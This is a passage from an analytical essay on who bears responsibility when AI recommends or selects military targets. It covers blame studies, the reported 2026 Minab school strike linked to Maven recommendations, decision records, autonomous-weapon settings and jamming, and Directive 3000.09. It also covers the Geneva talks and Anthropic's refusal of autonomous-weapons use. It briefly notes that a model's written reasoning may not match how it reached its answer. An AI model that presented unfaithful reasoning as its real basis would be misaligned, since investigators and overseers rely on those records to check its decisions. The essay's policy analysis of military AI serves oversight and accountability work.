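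The reply is convincing when the decision to deploy was careless, but less so when everyone took reasonable care. Suppose that developers tested a weapon thoroughly, found one wrong attack in 10,000 and disclosed it, and that a commander used the weapon only where few civilians were likely to be. If it still kills a baker, calling the commander a criminal would punish him for bad luck. The state can owe the family compensation even if no one is to blame, and a rule that the state pays regardless of fault would cover many of the cases that worry Matthias and Sparrow. Sparrow could still object that a just war requires someone to be morally responsible for the death, even if the state pays.

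Advisory AI fits these arguments less well, because a person chooses the target and could refuse. That person has control, at least formally, but may lack knowledge. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) considers software that mistakes a hospital for a command centre. The commander accepts a score of nearly 100 percent under time pressure, the analyst cannot see the data behind it, and the programmer wrote the algorithm months or years earlier. Each contributed to the attack and can blame someone else. It is hard to divide responsibility among several contributors, and large organisations faced this problem long before they used AI.

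### Blaming the nearest operator

Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. A crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised operators' mistakes, although automation and poor displays had limited what the operators could understand and do.

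The officer could end up in the same position. Her name is on the order, but the people who connected the old database, set the threshold and gave her 40 cases a day are hard to identify. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* similarly criticizes holding the last person liable for an outcome they could not realistically predict or prevent.

Elish examined a few prominent accidents and the coverage that followed, so her work explains how blame can shift but not how often it does. Organisations can also protect their operators from blame. Having limited control does not always excuse an operator. The adviser on the Vincennes worked within a badly arranged system, but he could have checked his own console.

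Several experiments have tested how people assign blame or feel responsibility when a machine is involved. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked survey participants about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Cancelling would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Of the participants asked about the AI, 72 percent were comfortable making moral judgements about it, compared with 51 percent of those asked about the autonomous drone. More than 80 percent of the participants who were comfortable making such judgements said that the decision-maker should launch the strike, whether it was the pilot, the AI or the drone.

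Participants tended to blame the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but did not show this pattern with the machines. Malle and colleagues attribute this to the pilot's place in a chain of command, which can justify a launch. An officer who refuses a recommendation may therefore expect more criticism than one who follows it. The surveys did not test this directly, because nobody in them received advice from a machine.

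The closest evidence on how people judge someone who accepts or rejects AI advice comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in cases where a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. The doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either standard or unusual care. When the AI recommended standard care, jurors judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting a recommendation of unusual care. If military investigators reacted in the same way, an officer could reduce her own risk of blame by following advice that looked conventional, even when she doubted it. But targeting has no exact counterpart to a medical standard of care, and the study tested members of the public, not military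 investigators.

Advice can also change how responsible the decision-maker feels. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. Each cadet worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. However, an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the difficult cases. The cadets' ratings suggest that people may feel less responsible even when their formal authority is unchanged, but the experiment does not show that feeling less responsible made their decisions worse.

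### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab. According to Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026), the school was beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Legal experts wrote in a letter published by Just Security that easily accessible online information and commercial satellite images indicated that the building had been a school for a decade.

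Most of the dead were children, but sources disagree on the total. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the local prosecutor put the total at 156, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Iranian state media reported 168, which Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also cited in March as a reported total (OHCHR's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement* (2026)). Iranian officials had put it at 175 or more.

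The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The UN mission attributed it to two American cruise missiles. Shalev identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war fires. A preliminary Pentagon investigation reportedly found American forces responsible. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that President Trump first blamed Iran and that the administration has not directly accepted responsibility. According to Shalev, Admiral Cooper said in May that the Pentagon inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In *UN Report*, an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) describes a weaker admission, that the attack correlated with American strikes on military sites nearby.

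The account of how the school became a target depends on anonymous sources involved in the internal review. Bloomberg interviewed them, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said. Military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and changes to the team's role.

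If this account is right, the error was in a record that predated the recommendation, and Maven passed it on. A recent satellite image or an online search could have exposed the mistake, but rechecking the same record would not have. Nobody has published evidence of how long anyone spent on the target or what information that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human process, but neither identified who approved the strike.

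*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that press accounts citing American officials also blame ignored warnings. The content of those warnings could decide the legal question. If someone warned that this building was a school, whoever ignored the warning may have known that the target was civilian. A general warning that many records were out of date would show only that planners knew of a risk, and the case would then depend on whether recklessness is enough.

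The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the failure to identify it as a school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission did not have the Pentagon's findings, and the United States did not answer three letters from the mission. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

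Lawyers have criticised the reasoning as well. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes it, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes an attack that nobody directed at a specific military target. If planners believed the school was a Guard facility, they aimed at one building for a military reason. The strike could still be a serious failure of verification, but calling it indiscriminate needs more explanation. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the strike may have been criminal if it resulted from recklessness, even if nobody meant to hit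 a school.

A prosecution would face practical obstacles too. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Trumbull (2026) argues more generally in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after an attack kills civilians. An attack's legality depends largely on what the attackers knew at the time, and they usually hold the evidence of what they knew.

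The Pentagon's inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. By July the Pentagon had not released any results, and The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that a related intelligence review had been delayed (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November.

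Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the Iran war in general had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Software can work as programmed and still present a ten-year-old label as current. It would help to establish who was at fault if we knew whether Maven displayed the age of the record, and whether Palantir or the military made that choice.

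*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) also reports that Maven was running Anthropic's Claude during the war. Anthropic had refused in February to let its models operate fully autonomous weapons, but this refusal did not cover recommendations that a person approves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His answer may well be accurate, since a supplier does not necessarily see what a military customer does with its model. Without that knowledge, the supplier cannot explain the decision, even if its model contributed to it.

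### Records that would allow someone to reconstruct the decision

An investigator can answer most of these questions only if the headquarters kept the right records when it made the decision. The officer's approval of the baker's truck would require at least the following records.

| Record | Contents in the officer's case | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The video and the intercept, with their dates and sources | Whether the information was out of date |
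| Model version and settings | The software in use that day, its threshold and the weight given to each source | Whether an update or a setting caused the error, and who chose it |
| Options shown | All eight candidates in order, with their scores, warnings and any alternatives | What the officer could see |
| Time spent | When the recommendation arrived, when she decided and which files she opened | Whether she had time to check |
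| Changes made | Every difference between the software's proposal and the final order | Which parts of the order came from her |
| Reasons | A short note, written before the attack, on why she accepted or rejected the target | What she believed at the time |

The record should also name the people who validated the target, set the threshold and approved the attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend designating one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement involving AI-generated targets. This would stop everyone from blaming someone else, but if the designated person is a junior officer with no say over staffing or software, it could create the kind of scapegoat Elish describes. The person should be senior enough to add reviewers, slow the work or stop using the system.

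If the software includes a language model, the headquarters has to save the instructions, the documents the model retrieved and the answer, as well as the model's version number, because the same question can produce a different answer the next time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also preserve the model's written reasoning. This can help investigators, but such reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer.

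A time log can prove that 20 seconds were too short for a phone call, but it cannot prove that an officer who kept a file open for ten minutes was reading it. Written reasons can turn into stock phrases, but two additional questions would make them more useful. *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* proposes asking whether the operator can explain why the system recommended the target and what its weaknesses are. Summers describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A record of both advisers' answers would show whether anyone had made the policy judgement or just assumed that a lawful target was worth attacking.

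Commanders can also use these records before anything goes wrong. If 8 percent of recommendations are wrong and the errors are independent, a reviewer who approves 50 in a row has a 98 percent chance of having approved at least one wrong target. If the log also shows that each approval took 20 seconds, the commander has good reason to suspect that the review is not working, and would find it hard to claim later that nobody could have known about the problem.

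The military unit under investigation should not be the only one with access to its records. Investigators were able to correct the Vincennes crew's account because the ship's tapes survived and the Navy released a detailed report. After Minab, the UN mission had to work without the Pentagon's evidence, and members of Congress were still asking for it months later. An independent inspector with a protected copy could check the official explanation from outside the chain of command, and the government would not have to publish secret intelligence.

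## When the machine may select the target itself

All of those records depend on somebody having decided to attack this particular truck. With an autonomous weapon system, the officer would decide earlier to attack a kind of target in a given area, and the weapon would find the truck. Supporters' arguments for these weapons are strongest where a human decision would come too late, could not reach the weapon, or would make the result worse.

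### Missiles, jammed drones and approvals that do harm

Because the earth curves, a ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at five metres when the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in about 30. If ten of the slower missiles arrive together and a person takes ten seconds to approve each interception, the tenth approval comes after 100 seconds, when the missile has already hit.

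The last layer of defence has even less time to react. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely reportedly used its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect targets and fire at them by itself, to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. At 270 metres per second, the missile was about six seconds from the ship. Armies use a land version of the gun to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells.

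A short calculation shows why this differs from the truck. Let *r* be the share of the software's targets that are real, *g* the share of wrong targets that a reviewer would stop, and *d* the share of real targets lost because the reviewer was slow or refused by mistake. If a wrong attack costs *C* and losing a real target costs *L*, review is worthwhile when

$$(1-r)\,g\,C > r\,d\,L$$

Suppose the ship's software is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer would stop 80 percent of its mistakes, and a wrong attack does as much harm as a missed missile. Review is worthwhile only if it lets through fewer than about 0.8 percent of the real missiles. For the truck, the software is right 75 percent of the time, and a wrong attack might do five times as much harm as a lost launcher. Review is then worthwhile even if every real launcher drives away during the review, because attacking without review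 would do more harm than good.

The second argument is jamming, and most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. A drone often loses its radio link in the last stretch of an attack, when it flies low and the ground blocks any signal that gets through the jamming. Ukrainian companies sell a module that takes over at that point. The pilot picks a vehicle on the video and locks the software onto it, and the software follows the vehicle's image until impact, even if the link is lost.

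Kateryna Bondar's CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. These figures are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial. They measure how often drones hit the vehicle the pilot chose, so they are not evidence that software can choose the right vehicle.

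Jamming is therefore a good reason to let a drone finish an attack, but a weaker reason to let it start one. Even letting it finish is risky. If the drone flies its last kilometre without a link at 20 metres per second, nobody can call it off for 50 seconds, and a family may walk up to the truck in that time. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can watch and steer to the end. But the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

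The third argument is about accuracy. If software is right 90 percent of the time, adding an officer with the habits that Berger and colleagues found would lower the team's accuracy to 78 percent. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine does not need to fire to protect itself, and it has no fear or anger. Arkin also says a machine could avoid scenario fulfilment, the human error that Navy specialists suspected on the Vincennes.

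This is a fair objection to the assumption that a human decision makes an attack more accurate. But it holds only if the software is more accurate than a person in the place where the force uses it, and models that worked in Afghanistan did badly in the Philippines. An officer also judges more than whether the software has labeled a target correctly.

### What people still decide before launch

Suppose the officer sends out an armed drone to look for launchers by itself. People still decide where it may search, for how long, what types of target it may attack, what score a target must exceed before it attacks, how many times it may fire, and when it must stop or request human input. These decisions are her remaining control over the result.

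Some of their effect can be estimated. If the search area is *A* square kilometres, there are *ρ* other vehicles in each, and the software mistakes a share *f* of them for launchers, the expected number of wrong attacks is

$$W = A\,\rho\,f$$

In the earlier example, eight of the 980 vehicles that were not launchers, or about 0.8 percent, scored above the strict threshold. The table applies that rate to a drone that attacks everything above the threshold.

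| Setting | Other vehicles it meets | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 square kilometres with 20 other vehicles in each | 200 | 1.6 |
| Half the area | 100 | 0.8 |
| The full area, in a desert with one vehicle per square kilometre | 10 | 0.08 |
| The first area for five hours, with 50 vehicles driving in each hour | 450 | 3.6 |

If the weapon were limited to one attack, it could make at most one wrong attack in any row. The software is the same in every row, so a force judging whether a weapon is acceptable has to consider the setting too. The ship's gun is easier to justify than the drone partly because few civilian objects fly towards a warship just above the waves.

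The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the officer knows the area. The number of vehicles may triple if a market opens that morning, and a rate measured at 0.8 percent in summer may be much higher in snow.

### Why settings made in advance can fail

In 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing the gun's intended target during an exercise. Both airmen survived. The crew had activated the gun while the aircraft was still within range. The aircraft met the gun's targeting criteria, and once the gun was active it could attack without anyone choosing the target.

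The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its objection on this kind of uncertainty. In a paper urging states to act, it argues that people who use such a weapon will probably not know exactly who or what it will strike. A gunner also has no control over a shell after firing it, but she knows where it is going.

A setting for target type can't remove the problem, because many objects are military only for a time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A tank, a missile or a military radar is a military objective "by nature", so the risk that it has become civilian is much lower. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, which would allow an attack on a rocket launcher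 but not on a truck that sometimes carries rockets. The rule would help less with mistaken identity, since a weapon that mistakes a roof rack for a launch rail would classify the vehicle as a rocket launcher.

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using one would not seriously risk breaking the law. The law protects fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, and recognising a surrender can depend on a gesture. The ICRC's view is a judgement by lawyers with long experience of wars, and nobody has measured how often such weapons would attack protected people. Soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering, but a soldier can recognise an unfamiliar way of giving up, whereas a weapon that selects people by their shape or movement may have no category for it.

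Proportionality is even harder to judge in advance, because the commander doesn't know where the attack will happen. That may not matter over open sea, but in a town the same launcher may stand in an empty yard at noon and outside a clinic at one o'clock. A programmer could forbid attacks within 500 metres of any building marked as civilian, which would remove many of the worst cases. But that rule works only if the map is correct, and military records reportedly still listed the school at Minab as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

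A person who misjudges one truck may judge the next one correctly, but identical software repeats its mistake wherever the same conditions occur. If 50 drones have the same fault, a limit of one attack per drone still allows 50 wrong attacks. The force would also need a limit for the whole group and a way to recall it. A recall needs a communications link, and one of the main reasons for building such drones is that the link may fail. Heavier jamming therefore strengthens the case for these drones but makes a repeated error harder to stop. A timer that ends the mission after ten minutes works without a link, so short missions are the most dependable safeguard.

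### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. On 5 June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

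The directive separates weapons by who selects the target, and it defines autonomous weapons in the usual way. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and identify candidates, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target.

Under these definitions, a weapon in consent mode is semi-autonomous and a weapon in veto mode is autonomous, even if a person is watching and can stop it. The directive calls a weapon in veto mode "operator-supervised". Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, with some exceptions.

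| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A guided shell fired at the truck the officer chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that keeps following that truck after losing its link | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from incoming missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, under an exception for local defence |
| A drone that searches an area for launchers and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes |
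| Software that only lists trucks for an officer | Probably not a weapon system at all | No |

The second row applies only while the drone follows the same truck. If it loses sight of the truck behind a building and starts following a similar one on the other side, it has in effect selected a target. A tester would have to stage that situation with lookalike vehicles to find out which category the drone belongs in. The 2012 version expressly required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not select new targets after losing communications.

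The exception for local defence makes sense because there is little time to respond, but it covers weapons with a bad record. A battery like the Patriots of 2003 would probably qualify, since it defends people on the ground against sudden or massed attacks. The directive still requires tests and a legal review for such weapons.

Every weapon under the directive must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called it a flexible term and said that it does not require manual control of the weapon, but that people must be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use it. An officer who approved the search area, the duration and the target type could meet that standard without seeing the truck.

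The directive's more specific requirements are about engineering and training. The Pentagon must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch its functions on and off. These requirements would address several faults that contributed to the Patriot shootings, if somebody acts on the test results, which nobody did before 2003.

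The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as an official told Breaking Defense (2023) when the revision appeared. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon can waive the reviews and that the rules do not apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones. Because the directive is departmental policy, a later administration can change it without asking Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that senators have begun to write their own rules.

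Just Security argued in July that the pending update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Clearer definitions would help, but they would still leave "appropriate" open to interpretation, and how much a commander has to know before launch depends on what that word means.

### The US Army, Britain and Austria

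Armies authorised attacks on types of target long before they had machine-learning software. Under the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60 (2023), a commander approves a list of the most valuable types of target, standards for how accurate and recent a report must be, and guidance on how and when to attack each type. If rocket launchers are listed for immediate attack, a fire-control cell can attack one as soon as a report meets those standards, without asking the commander again.

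This is close to what a commander does before launching an autonomous weapon, which weakens the claim that deciding in advance is a complete break with past practice. The difference is that the weapon, rather than a person, applies the criteria to the particular truck. A sergeant who receives the report may wonder why a rocket launcher is parked outside a bakery, even if the commander's criteria don't mention bakeries.

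The Pentagon has since revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian tabloid's summary of a Bloomberg report. The headline translates as "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars," but the summary supports only a larger role for AI, which could mean more recommendations for people to approve.

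Britain is building a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its forces. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review committed more than £1 billion to the project and set delivery for 2027, so much of the work falls in 2026. Such a web can serve either arrangement, by getting data about the truck to an officer faster or by sending it directly to a weapon.

A 2022 British Ministry of Defence paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this could mean supervision in real time or control through settings fixed in advance, depending on the case. The British formula is therefore very similar to the American one, and both leave the hardest decision, what human involvement is appropriate, to whoever judges the context.

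Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in November, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most governments there held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, but Russia held that they already cover these weapons.

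### What governments agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The ICRC often cites the treaty's fourth protocol, which banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. That precedent is encouraging, but armed forces had invested much less in blinding lasers than they now have in drones.

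A group of government experts had spent three years preparing a text. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair told a later meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July draft defined lethal autonomous weapons and included a ban on using them where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also included specific measures for human judgement and control, and requirements for realistic testing and for predictable, traceable and explainable behaviour.

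The July draft, however, dropped one of the strongest limits in earlier versions, which restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It also did not prohibit weapons that target people. The ICRC asked for both limits but still considered the draft good enough to begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion about the final report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), though it thought the text understated governments' progress.

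On 21 November the member states gave the experts a mandate to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, instead of starting negotiations on a treaty. They postponed deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the experts have finished drafting.

Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Decisions need consensus, so a few states can block what most want. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called it disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

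The agreement requires the experts to produce a text rather than only hold more discussions, but delegates will have to draft it without knowing whether it will be binding. A state may accept strict wording in a voluntary framework and then refuse to make it law, or it may weaken the wording throughout in case the text becomes a treaty.

The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Reuters reports that some observers want states to consider a process outside the convention. Governments used such processes to agree treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, so a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might also lack the states that build the most advanced ones. It could still change what its members buy and which operations they join.

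### How rules for weapons miss recommendations

International talks have produced no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, but nearly every proposed definition includes engaging a target without human intervention. A program that recommends a truck as a target and waits for an officer's approval falls outside these definitions, whether the officer approves after half an hour of checking or after 20 seconds, as staff in Gaza reportedly did.

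Strict rules that apply only to autonomous weapons could make matters worse. Suppose a company's drone selects and attacks trucks by itself, and the law requires two years of tests and a senior review before anyone may use it. The company could add a "confirm" button and send each target to an operator who handles 300 an hour. She would have 12 seconds for each, and her approvals would add little to the software's accuracy. The weapon would then legally count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the review.

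CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat the whole chain from sensor to weapon as one weapon system. The Pentagon would then have to review the software that ranks the targets together with the gun that fires. This closes the most obvious gap, since a flaw in either can kill. But it is hard to decide which parts of the chain to include. The Maven Smart System took in 179 data sources in one command, and a rule that made each of them part of a weapon would either halt routine updates or turn the review into a formality.

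Limits on targets, area and duration suit autonomous weapons. For decision-support systems, which do harm only through their users, Blanchard and Bruun emphasize whether those users can challenge a wrong output.

Their approach fits the experiments well, since people caught more errors when they could check the evidence themselves. It also avoids defining "weapon" so broadly that the word includes a database. But it is hard to enforce. An inspector can read a search area or a time limit in a weapon's settings, but staff's ability to disagree depends on their workload and on how earlier refusals were treated. A government could report that its staff are free to reject any target while its commanders reward them for the number they approve.

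Rules for users would be easier to check if they came with numbers that a headquarters already has or could easily collect, such as the time spent on each target, the share of recommendations refused, and the results of tests that plant wrong targets in the list. The bill that would require a non-AI source for every AI-generated target would also make checking easier, because an auditor can ask to see the source. None of this needs to wait for the Geneva talks, whose mandate covers autonomous weapons.

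Some limits on autonomous weapons would also be useful for systems that recommend targets to a person. A rule that permits only targets that are military by nature would have kept the baker's truck off an autonomous weapon's list, provided the software had correctly labelled it as a truck. For recommendations, a rule based on the same distinction could require extra checks before a person approves any vehicle or building that is military only because of its present use, since outdated information is most harmful for those targets.

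### Anthropic's refusal

Suppliers can also restrict what a customer does with their software. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude model on classified networks, but Anthropic had not agreed to the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

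His argument about weapons was narrower than many campaigners'. He described partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine as vital to the defence of democracies, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical too. He objected that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and wrote that it had not accepted. By this reasoning, the refusal could end when the models improve, but the ICRC's objection to machines targeting people would remain.

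The Pentagon's spokesman said that it had no wish to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was over who sets the limits. Officials held that the law and the military's own rules do, and that a company should not have a veto over operations. This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier's management, and a commander needs to know that his software will work in an emergency. But any supplier may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the Pentagon's own directive requires weapons to work reliably before anyone uses them.

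On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law, so the company remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

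OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. According to the terms it published, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause refers to Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgement but does not require a person to approve each target. The limit may therefore exclude very little, and it would exclude even less if a revised directive required less human judgement. Like Anthropic's limit, it does not cover using a model to list targets for a person to choose from.
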